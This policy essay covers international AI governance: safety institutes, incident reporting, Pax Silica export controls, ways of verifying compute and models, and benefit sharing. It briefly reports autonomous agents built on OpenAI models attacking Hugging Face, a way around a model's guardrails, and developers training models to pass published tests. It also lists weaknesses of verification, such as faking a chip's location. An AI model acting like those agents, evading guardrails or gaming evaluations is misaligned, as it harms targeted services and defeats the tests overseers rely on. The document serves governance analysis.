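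Much of this work is supposed to happen in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began with the Bletchley summit, where governments agreed to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, according to the British government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Britain set up the first national AI safety institute at the same time, and others followed. The institutes' experts first met in San Francisco in November 2024, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Business News Wales' *UK to Bring Global AI Developers Together Ahead of AI Action Summit* gives the meeting's purpose as agreeing on priorities and sharing knowledge.

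The Paris signatories recognized that the network can make methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. Access matters most to countries that cannot afford to test a frontier model themselves. A government without an institute could look up a model in the shared repository before allowing a ministry or hospital to use it.

The signatories suggested that the repository could include benchmarking tools and protocols for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. However, developers can train a model on published test questions until its score means very little, and attackers can learn from published red-teaming methods. Institutes therefore have to keep some of their tests secret, and outsiders have to trust the institutes about those tests.

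Even if test results were perfectly comparable, governments could disagree about how much risk is acceptable. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the Paris Declaration contains no shared risk limits. Two governments could agree that a model breaks into 89% of the practice networks, yet one could ban it while the other bought it for its security services.

### What an incident report needs

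A rule on incident reports has to settle what counts as an incident, how soon to report it, who receives the report and what the recipient may do with it. The Paris signatories made some progress on the first question by naming serious cyber incidents, serious failures of control over AI, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which would presumably include near misses. But they only recognized the value of aligning their classifications, so one country may still treat an incident as a routine bug when another considers it serious. They committed to sharing information but set no deadline and didn't require any particular report, whether from companies to governments, between governments or between companies.

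The July attack on Hugging Face illustrates why a reporting deadline would matter. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that autonomous software built on its models had targeted another website before that attack. If the company knew about the earlier episode at the time, a rule requiring a report within days could have alerted other developers before July.

Companies have reasons not to report incidents, because a report is also an admission. The Paris text adds to this problem in one respect, since the clearer the law on liability for large-scale damage becomes, the more a company risks by reporting an incident that might have caused some. A later agreement could encourage reporting by restricting the use of reports in lawsuits, or by penalizing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. The clause on whistleblowers also helps by giving employees a way to report incidents that their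 company has not.

Governments have their own secrets to protect, since a detailed account of how an AI system broke into a network can show others how to do it again. Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. In practice, close allies may get detailed warnings while everyone else gets a public summary. That would be reasonable for most incidents, but a country outside the alliance could be running the same vulnerable software.

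### Why governments start with technical cooperation

Governments have tended to cooperate on testing and research before taking on harder commitments. At Bletchley, they agreed to support research. Britain and Canada started with a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, added one on growth and innovation in 2025, and took up security standards and sensitive reporting only when they renewed the first partnership in 2026.

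Countries give up little by sharing testing methods, because they can still use them afterwards, while a country that exports advanced chips loses part of its lead. Britain's prime minister offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute at the Paris meeting, and Takaichi pointed to the expertise of Japan's institute. Singapore's safety institute develops evaluation tools and best practices that other countries can use.

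AI researchers who disagree about how dangerous the technology is can still agree on testing methods, such as how many attempts a model should get in a hacking test.

These agreements also don't require signatories to share much secret information. Sensitive findings are exempt from publication, so none of the Paris signatories had to show the others anything to sign.

Some of the qualifications in the Paris text may also have a less flattering explanation, which is that states weakened the commitments to reach agreement. In the earlier example, the safety standard alone was worth −1 to state B, so B would have vetoed it. If A has no chips to offer, the two can still agree by weakening the standard until B loses nothing by accepting it. Governments give up little by agreeing on how to test a model, but they could give up a great deal by agreeing to hold back a model that fails, and they have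 mostly avoided that question.

Weakening a text doesn't always bring in the most important parties. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The US and Chinese governments were meanwhile discussing their own channel for AI concerns.

Britain will try again with a larger group in 2027, when it chairs the G20, which includes both countries. It wants the members to agree on a "Manchester Compact", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Three of the four guardrails the British government has proposed for it are mainly technical: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. Britain's AI Security Institute was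 to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

### What happens when a model fails

Suppose an institute finds that a new model has a very dangerous capability. Under the Paris Declaration, the developer should disclose it and must have a way to shut the model down. But no clause requires the developer to shut the model down or delay its release.

At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not sufficiently address its risks. The Paris signatories cited the Seoul commitments as groundwork but didn't repeat the promise to stop. The Seoul commitments also had a weakness, because each company wrote the framework for judging its own models.

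The commitment to strict compliance with safety standards is the Paris clause most likely to have consequences, but it covers only standards that national authorities set or recognize. It therefore requires nothing in countries without such rules, and in countries with strict rules and a regulator, a failed test could keep a model off the market even without the declaration. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

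The compliance condition gives the same result. Shared tests and incident reports make state A more likely to notice when state B cheats, but they don't increase what B loses by cheating, and without the chips no detection rate was high enough to meet the condition. Better tests are still useful because no penalty can work if nobody detects the breach, and published results may persuade some customers to avoid a dangerous model.

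Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, responded to the Call by asking every country to license AI systems before development and again before release. He also asked countries to make executives criminally liable for significant harm and to exclude companies from the market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. Market exclusion would turn a failed test into an economic loss, which the Paris Declaration does not do.

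Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks governments needn't wait for an international agreement, which would take years to negotiate. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could already hold the leading developers to account by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. Enforcement would reach most of the big companies, but it relies heavily on the US government's willingness to prosecute some of the country's most valuable firms.

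## Security commitments: protecting chips, models and supply chains

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export control law to order the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable and to a more restricted model, Mythos 5. The order followed a report of a way around Fable's guardrails. According to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, Anthropic had no technical means of blocking only foreigners, so it cut off everyone, including the US National Security Agency.

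The order took a model off the market within days because of a safety flaw, which no clause of the Paris Declaration could do. But governments mostly use export controls to keep technology away from rivals, and their international security commitments have the same purpose.

### What governments protect and how

The supply chain for advanced AI runs from mines to data centres, and at some points it depends on a single country. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2024 China refined 91% of the rare earths that go into magnets and made 94% of sintered permanent magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures in Al Bayan's *باكس سيليكا.. التحالف الذي يعيد رسم خريطة القوة*. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* notes that China has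 already used its position in rare earths to pressure Japan and the United States. Governments also want to protect model weights and engineers' know-how, which are harder to guard than machines because a thief can copy them without the owner noticing.

Export controls work best on goods with few suppliers. A country that is the only seller can cut off a buyer by itself, but if three countries sell close substitutes, all three must refuse. Otherwise the buyer will switch suppliers, and the country that refused will lose the sale without keeping the goods from the buyer. This is presumably why the United States coordinated its October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with the Netherlands and Japan. Multilateral controls of this kind are national laws that governments keep aligned, much as nuclear suppliers do, and each government still makes its own licensing decisions.

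Controls can also alienate friendly countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* reports that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the second tier and resented the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration withdrew the framework, and all three countries have since joined Pax Silica.

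Governments have several other instruments:

- Investment screening lets a government review or block deals that would pass technology to a rival. It can cover money going out as well as coming in. Under a 2023 US programme, some American investments abroad are illegal and others require notice to the Treasury.
- Security standards set out how a laboratory or data centre must guard its weights and equipment.
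- Trusted-supplier rules give approved firms better treatment than others.

Pax Pass is a US trusted-supplier scheme for shipments through Panama. Approved shippers of chips and minerals are to get faster processing in return for checks on their cargo and its origin. The scheme is starting as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities, and Tanner and colleagues report that it will expand to other Pax Silica economies if it succeeds. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* points out that the tracking data could help governments enforce export controls. Pax Pass therefore links a security measure to an economic reward, though the reward goes to individual firms rather than states.

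### How Pax Silica grew

The United States launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. The first signatories of its declaration were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) covers the whole supply chain from minerals and energy to frontier models. The signatories intend to cooperate on investment security. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, but they don't promise to adopt the same ones.

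The United States seems to choose partners largely for what they can supply. The Atlantic Council mentions chipmaking expertise in Japan and South Korea, minerals in Australia, and energy and capital in Qatar and the Emirates. The Netherlands attended the first summit but didn't sign, despite repeated American requests. It joined at the second in June 2026, along with nine others, including Germany, Kazakhstan and the EU. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) lists the EU's reasons as stronger supply chains, new business opportunities and, perhaps surprisingly for a US-led initiative, Europe's technological sovereignty.

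The June summit also produced a separate text for a wider group, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published in full. Its 35 signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, plan to deepen cooperation on supply chains, and intend to work together to expand access to computing power. They will also "explore opportunities" to export AI technology jointly. These commitments do not oblige signatories to license chip sales or fund data centres.

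Only ten of the 25 Pax Silica signatories signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. India, Qatar and the Emirates joined the original seven. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign, so the declaration covers neither the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines nor the leading maker of advanced chips. Their absence may not mean much, since the State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat" and later members may not have been invited. But any protections that the five proposed working groups design will have a large gap until both take part.

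### Economic security as national security

The San Francisco signatories affirm that "economic security is fundamental to national security". They reason, in the text that Tulsa Today reprints, that a country isn't secure unless its critical systems and technologies are, and that lasting economic security requires both protecting those systems and technologies and promoting innovation.

The signatories want to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and they define security and economic purposes as one. A government therefore needn't show that a leaked technology has a military use, because undue economic leverage is enough. It can also justify investing in a partner's port or mine as a security measure. This makes it hard to classify rules by purpose, as one can with most chip controls.

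The promise of trade among trusted partners also makes export controls easier to justify domestically. Israel Trade (2026), a government trade office, described Pax Silica as a bargain in which Israel commits to rigorous export controls and gains preferential access to a "circle of trust". The declaration contains no such exchange, which would be issue linkage. On access, the signatories wrote only that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and they did not make that access conditional on export controls.

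Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, has given two main reasons for it. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said that opponents were using supply chains for political coercion. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that he argued at the June summit that governments should approach AI primarily through opportunity rather than restriction. He mentioned the dangers of AI only briefly, as threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security.

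Neither the two Pax Silica texts nor the Joint Statement commits its signatories to test models, report incidents or keep AI systems under human control. The Joint Statement mentions testing only to say that builders and others should be free to "test, deploy, and scale" AI. The closest the San Francisco Declaration comes to model safety is a reference to the "misuse" of sensitive technologies and a proposed working group on the security and resilience of AI.

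The July attack on Hugging Face illustrates the gap, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out and no thief or hostile state had acquired the technology. The San Francisco signatories might count Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, but they have made no commitment about the agents that attacked it.

The Joint Statement also welcomes innovation in open-source models, whose weights nobody can guard after release. A working group would need to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, and would need tests to do so.

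### Exclusion, dependence and missing penalties

US officials have described Pax Silica as "not about isolating others", but critics in IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* see it as part of a division of the world economy into blocs. A draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on in August 2026 supports the critics. The draft, meant for signatories of the Joint Statement, warned that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It didn't name China, but a US official confirmed its purpose to Reuters. According to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, the letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it.

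Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. IntelliNews (2026) reported that both Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which has joined only the Chinese body, objected to the American idea.

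An agreement to keep chips from China doesn't need China's signature, but making membership exclusive would harm safety. If the Chinese organisation later set up common tests or a system for incident reports, Pax Silica members would have to stay out, leaving fewer countries that both sides trusted to check results.

Export controls might make up for China's absence if they kept it far enough behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) acknowledges that strong chip controls and very strong protection of weights could make international cooperation unnecessary for a while, because the US government could then control frontier AI through its own laws. That was reasonable in 2024 but looks much less plausible now. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cheap Chinese open-weight models taking market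 share from American ones, and *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

The June order against Anthropic is the best evidence for the second criticism, that members depend too much on the United States. It was still in force on 25 June, when 35 governments signed a statement in Washington about shared AI opportunity. On that day none of their citizens could use two of the best American models. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, thought the order showed that US officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their own AI export programme.

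The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility undercuts global safety and governance. According to Fortune (2026), the United States was still essentially running a licensing regime for frontier models, although an executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A partner deciding whether to rely on American AI could find reasons to expect licensing and reasons not to. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, adds that other countries were already frustrated with US technology and wanted more control over their own AI.

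The risk of a sudden cut-off, like the unrelated trade dispute in the earlier example, gives partners less reason to protect American technology. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". That may be true for the United States, but its partners lose out when Washington puts protection first.

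The third criticism is that neither Pax Silica declaration sets a penalty for breaking it. Each member enforces its own laws, so a country with weak export controls could let sensitive equipment through without violating anything it signed. Reuters reported only one penalty, exclusion from the group, and it was for joining a Chinese initiative, not for leaking technology. American officials could still punish a careless partner informally by delaying licences, but the partner couldn't know in advance what would trigger a delay.

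Helberg said after San Francisco that "Defining these foundations together lets us protect them together", according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Shared definitions are a sensible first step, since nobody can enforce a rule about sensitive technologies without knowing which ones it covers. Al Bayan expects the participants to negotiate next over which technologies deserve protection and on what terms equipment, knowledge and capital can move. Officials in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* likewise say the working groups are meant to turn common aims into practical protection.

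### How secrecy gets in the way of safety checks

Security rules that restrict who can see a technology conflict with shared tests and inspections, which require outsiders to see it. The June order barred access for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside". That would have included a British government scientist testing Fable for dangerous capabilities. The United States had found a safety flaw serious enough to withdraw a model, and the withdrawal kept foreign experts from examining it.

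Inspectors who visit a data centre may learn how many advanced chips a country has and where it keeps them, which would help a saboteur. If they examine the work done there, they may also see training methods worth billions of dollars. An engineer who acts as a whistleblower by reporting a dangerous experiment to a foreign regulator may also disclose the kind of knowledge that the San Francisco signatories want to protect.

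Security can also make safety agreements easier to check. If a model's weights can't leave a data centre, inspectors can monitor every copy by watching that one place. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree to monitoring. But a country under export controls has good reason to hide any chips it smuggles in, and it may not want to admit inspectors at all.

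### Checking without disclosing everything

Scher and Thiergart surveyed ways for one government to check another's AI work while learning as little else as possible. Some of the main ones are:

| Method | What the checking side learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Number and location of declared chips | The host must open its data centres |
| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
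| Limits on data flowing in and out of a group of chips | That the group can't usefully join a large training run elsewhere | Inspectors need access to the hardware |
| Re-running samples of the work in a data centre that both sides trust | Whether the work matches what the host declared | Both sides must believe that the site leaks nothing |
| Testing a model inside a sealed part of a chip | The results of the agreed test | A state might be able to break the seal |

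The second method relies on the speed of light. If a chip responds to a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location without revealing which building it is in or what it is computing.

Limits on data flow work because training a model across several sites requires moving far more data than running one. A page of text is a few kilobytes, but one full set of updates to a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is two terabytes. A narrow connection can therefore let answers out while making training across sites impractical. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But developers are finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that works today may be too loose in a few years.

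The last method is the most relevant to shared tests. Suppose state B wants to test whether state A's model can help with biological weapons. A won't hand over the weights, and B won't hand over its questions, because they are dangerous and A could train the model to pass them. Both sides approve a testing program and load the weights and the questions into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code. The program gives both sides only the score. B also has to confirm that the submitted model is the one A trains or deploys, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights.

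Even if all this works, B learns only what its questions can measure, and Scher and Thiergart warned that the science of testing was still at an early stage. They also thought that most of the methods in their survey needed years of research before use, and that current chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. In the meantime, governments can often substitute physical access for the missing technology, but inspectors then see more, which security officials object to. The conflict is therefore likely to be worst in the first years of an agreement and to ease as the technology improves.

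Changing the law could help sooner. Governments could exempt approved foreign testers from their export controls on models, and protect employees who report safety problems to a designated body. The proposed working group on security and resilience would be well suited to drafting both rules, since several of its ten members have their own safety institutes.

A more cautious option is for each country's own institute to do the testing and share only its conclusions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and the executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access before release. No secrets would have to leave the country, but foreign governments would have to trust the American institute's results without checking them. Close allies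 might accept that, but China almost certainly would not.

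## Economic commitments: market access and shared benefits

Proposals for AI agreements combine rewards for joining, such as computing power or access to frontier models, with penalties for staying out. For example, a government can refuse to trade AI products with another country until an outside body certifies that country's regulators, even if it can't inspect the country's laboratories.

| Kind of state | Penalty for staying out | Reward for joining |
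|---|---|---|
| Sells AI products to members and buys their chips | Strong | Moderate, because it can already buy much of what it wants |
| Has little AI industry | Weak, because it has few AI sales to lose | Strong, if it has the electricity and internet access to use the reward |
| Makes its own chips and models | Weak, unless it sells a lot to members | Weak |

The last row describes the hardest problem. In the earlier example, the safety standard alone left state B with a net loss of 1, and access to state A's chips was worth 3 to B. If B's own chips improved until access to A's was worth only 1, B would gain nothing from the package.

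### How jurisdictional certification would work

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out a penalty in some detail. States would found an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies or models:

1. Countries with leading AI companies regulate them at home and help other countries set up similar regulators.
2. A group of states founds the organisation, which writes minimum standards together with the national regulators.
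3. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
4. Members ban imports of AI products whose supply chains include an uncertified country.
5. Members stop exporting advanced chips, models and other sensitive AI technology to uncertified countries.
6. After some lead time, the organisation can make steps 4 and 5 a condition of certification, so that a country that goes on trading freely with uncertified states loses its own certificate.

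In one version of the standards, each country would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres couldn't rent chips to unlicensed firms. The 10²⁴ figure was only an example, and experts are far from agreeing on a threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

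National regulators would inspect the firms, so countries with frontier companies wouldn't have to show their training methods to foreigners. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms.

The sixth step deals with a common weakness of sanctions. Members lose sales when they punish a violator, so each hopes that the others will do it. If a member has to enforce the ban to keep its own certificate, enforcement becomes the default. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that fewer states would be willing to found such a regime, and that the exit of one key market could start a cascade. If the United States left, for instance, the other members would have to stop trading AI with it or lose their certificates, and most would probably rewrite the rule instead.

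Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines but leaves enforcement to governments. If American regulators find that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can bar its airlines from the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although nobody can reliably measure how much money laundering this prevented.

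Products made with AI are harder to stop than aircraft, because an official can't tell whether an engineer designed a car's brakes with an uncertified model. Many firms now use AI to write software and design products, so a ban on everything with uncertified AI in its supply chain could cover a large share of world trade. Members would have to limit the ban to a short list of products, such as AI services and the machines that run on them.

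Certifiers would also have to compare laws that differ in form. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore write their AI prohibitions only as absolute bans, while some other countries permit the same kinds of activity under conditions. Reporting duties differ in whether they name a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. The organisation could avoid some of this difficulty by judging results instead of wording, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it rates countries on 11 outcomes.

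### Would trade law allow it?

World Trade Organization rules generally require members to treat a product the same way whichever member it comes from. A ban based on the exporting country's AI laws seems to break that rule, so it would need an exception.

One exception to WTO rules covers measures necessary to protect life or health. WTO panels judge necessity by weighing the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect panels to readily accept AI safety as an important aim, and think well-designed controls would probably pass overall. Showing that no less restrictive alternative is available looks hardest. An exporting country could argue that the agreement's members should test each product instead of banning them all. Members could answer that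 a test at the border can't reveal a dangerous training run abroad, but this argument gives much less support for banning a translation app than for banning a frontier model.

A WTO dispute over shrimp is a closer precedent for an AI ban than anything about software. *AI4GCC* (Wozny, Renting and colleagues, 2023) cites the 1998 ruling to argue that carbon tariffs can be lawful. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles. The WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim but found the ban discriminatory, partly because the United States had required exporters to adopt essentially its own turtle programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then made the rules more flexible, and they survived a second challenge in 2001. An AI ban would therefore be legally safer if members had offered every exporter serious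 talks and accepted different laws that achieve the same result. International standards would also help, because the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on them.

Governments could also fall back on the GATT's exception for essential security interests, but their discretion to do so may be limited. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that it could review whether the required circumstances existed. The relevant clause covers war or another "emergency in international relations", and a slowly growing risk from AI might not qualify.

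### States that make their own chips and models

An export ban does little to a state that can supply itself, so the penalty has to be an import ban. China would lose whatever AI sales it makes to members, and possibly much more if the ban covered goods made with AI. It could retaliate by withholding rare earths. Its open-weight models would also be hard to keep out, since members would have to police their own companies' downloads. A shut-out China might turn the World AI Cooperation Organization into a rival certifier with its own market.

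The United States would be even harder to penalise. Few countries would give up American models and chips to punish it for rejecting a standard, and President Trump has already rejected international governance of AI. A certification scheme could start without one of the two powers, but it probably couldn't coerce either.

Certification looks more useful once the leading powers have agreed on a standard. It could then bring in other countries that want to sell AI abroad, and stop developers from moving to wherever the rules are weakest. Trager and colleagues also suggest starting with a smaller group, partly because other states might be more willing to compromise if a club could form without them.

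### How far climate clubs carry over to AI

Climate economists have studied a milder penalty, a tariff on imports from countries outside an agreement. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) modelled agreements to cut carbon emissions and found that, without sanctions on outsiders, the only stable ones required minimal cuts. Small trade penalties were enough to make a large agreement with deep cuts stable. One version combined a carbon price of $25 a ton with a 3% tariff on everything that members import from outsiders, according to the Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club*.

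A hypothetical country shows why a low tariff might be enough. Suppose it exports $200 billion of goods a year to club members. A 3% tariff costs it at most $6 billion a year, if its exporters absorb all of it. Suppose also that a $25 carbon price would lead it to cut 40 million tons of emissions a year, at costs ranging from almost nothing to $25 a ton. At an average of $12.50 a ton, joining costs $0.5 billion a year, so the country joins.

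If the club instead asks for a carbon price of $100 a ton, and cuts rise in proportion to the price, the country has to cut 160 million tons at an average cost of $50 a ton. That comes to $8 billion, so the country would rather pay the tariff. Quadrupling the carbon price makes joining 16 times as expensive, so a more demanding agreement may need a higher tariff to persuade countries to join.

This is a problem for a strict AI agreement. A state that believes it is racing for a decisive military or economic lead won't slow down to save $6 billion a year. A state with little AI industry could adopt the standard cheaply and might well join to avoid a small tariff, but that would do less for safety. Climate policy has less of this problem because a ton of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from, whereas one reckless developer outside an AI club could cause a catastrophe even if 150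 countries had joined.

An AI club also has no equivalent of a carbon price, the single number that members of a climate club can use to compare their efforts. Two AI laws may differ in dozens of ways. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes a design that also relies on a carbon price. The leading members, the United States and the EU in the model, set a high price, and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. In the model, global emission cuts were four and a half times as large as without coordination. An AI version could require full licensing only from countries with frontier developers and have the others license just their large data centres, but someone would have to decide what counts as a fair share.

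The uniform tariff itself may be worth copying. Customs officers can charge it on everything from a country without tracing anything, which avoids the problem raised by the car's brakes. Similarly, Wozny and colleagues prefer it because measuring the carbon in each product is expensive and open to fraud. But it seems harder to defend legally than a narrow ban, because a tariff on a country's shoes doesn't directly make its AI safer.

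Simulations don't yet show how well such tariffs work. Wozny and colleagues tested a club in a climate and trade simulator and got 2.09°C of warming, compared with 4.43°C without negotiations. However, they reported that the simulator's sanctions didn't affect countries' payoffs as expected, so it's unclear how much the tariffs contributed to the lower warming.

### What members could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that states or companies could share: the resources for building AI (such as computing power, skilled people and data), access to finished models, and money. Another option is joint research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes a project that would bring leading safety researchers together and give them computing power and advanced models.

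These benefits differ a lot in what they cost and in whether the giver can take them back. The ratings below are rough.

| Benefit | Cost to the giver | Risk of spreading dangerous capability | Withdrawal after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | High, because the recipient can train its own models | Difficult once the chips have arrived |
| Computing power over the internet | High but adjustable | Moderate, because the provider can check how customers use it | Easy |
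| Use of a model that stays on the developer's computers | Low to moderate | Moderate, because the developer can block some uses | Almost immediate |
| A copy of the model's weights | Low to copy, but the developer loses exclusivity | High for a frontier model | Practically impossible |
| Money | High | Low, although it can buy chips | Easy for future payments only |
| Joint research | Moderate | Low for most safety research, higher for work that makes models more capable | Partial, because researchers keep what they have learned |

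Computing power is the most flexible AI resource to share, since recipients can use it to train a model, adapt one or run an application. But large amounts are expensive. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that a single training run could use $1 billion of computing by 2027. In 2024, an American-led partnership pledged a tenth of that, $100 million, for training and AI access in developing countries. Governments could have development banks and donors pay part of the cost, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends.

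Access to models costs less to provide but may not be much of a reward, because people in most countries can already use leading chatbots. Lower prices would be a better reward. In January 2025, a year's ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Developers could charge less there, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

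States that build a frontier model together would have to decide who runs it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes two options. The joint project could run the model and give people direct access, or it could give a copy to a licensed organisation in each member state, which would then sell access at home. The second option would give members more control and let them adapt the model to local needs. However, if a member broke the agreement, its partners could revoke the licence but could not be sure they had recovered every copy.

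Recipients can use money more freely than other benefits, but promises of it are perhaps the least trustworthy. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. The Windfall Clause proposal would have AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. This might be easier to agree on before the profits exist, but until then a poor country would have no payments to lose.

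Joint research has a different weakness as an incentive. If a safety project publishes its results, an expelled country can still read them, but secrecy would mean that fewer developers could use them to make their models safer. Expulsion would still end the country's access to the project's computers and models. But the country would keep some of the benefit because, as *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) notes, people carry practical engineering knowledge with them.

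Under the compliance condition, only benefits that a state still stands to lose can deter it from cheating. Ten years of access to computing power over the internet is therefore a better incentive than chips of the same value delivered on the first day, because the recipient can break the agreement and keep the chips.

How useful these rewards are also depends on other investments, such as internet access and electricity. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Cables and power stations might help some countries more than a frontier model would. They also carry little risk of spreading dangerous capabilities and are hard to take back.

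Rewards for a rival need more care. A share of the winner's profits could make a lagging state less afraid of losing the race, and so less likely to neglect safety. But shared technology could bring that state close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. Dennis and colleagues report this second effect in some models of AI competition, which is a reason to offer rivals money or finished services before chips and training methods.

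### Do conditions coerce poorer states?

The benefits that a giver can withdraw most easily also leave the recipient most dependent. *Open Science, Closed Models* makes this point about scientists in poorer countries, who already rely heavily on models they can't inspect or run themselves. Subsidised access lets more of them take part but deepens their reliance on the provider, while open weights and regional computing centres reduce it.

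A powerful state could exploit that dependence. Dennis and colleagues describe a country that builds its public services on a foreign model and then has to accept new policies to keep using it. They also describe a subtler method, in which a frontier state restricts a technology that poorer countries could otherwise have bought, then offers to lift the restriction in return for concessions. This is what happens in the earlier example, where B joins only to keep its existing access to chips.

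*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) likewise stresses that rivalry between the United States and China already shapes the system through which AI benefits spread. Poorer countries have had little say in the rules so far. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN finding that 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while only the G7 countries took part in all seven.

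Defenders of conditions can reply that most international agreements are exchanges. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of the Nagoya Protocol, which one can crudely see as payment for access to genetic resources. The ozone and nuclear treaties also offered benefits to states that accepted limits. A poorer country can offer minerals, sites for data centres or help stopping chip smuggling. It also gains from safety rules, since it may have fewer resources to deal with a cyberattack or an engineered disease. Without conditions, frontier states would probably share much less.

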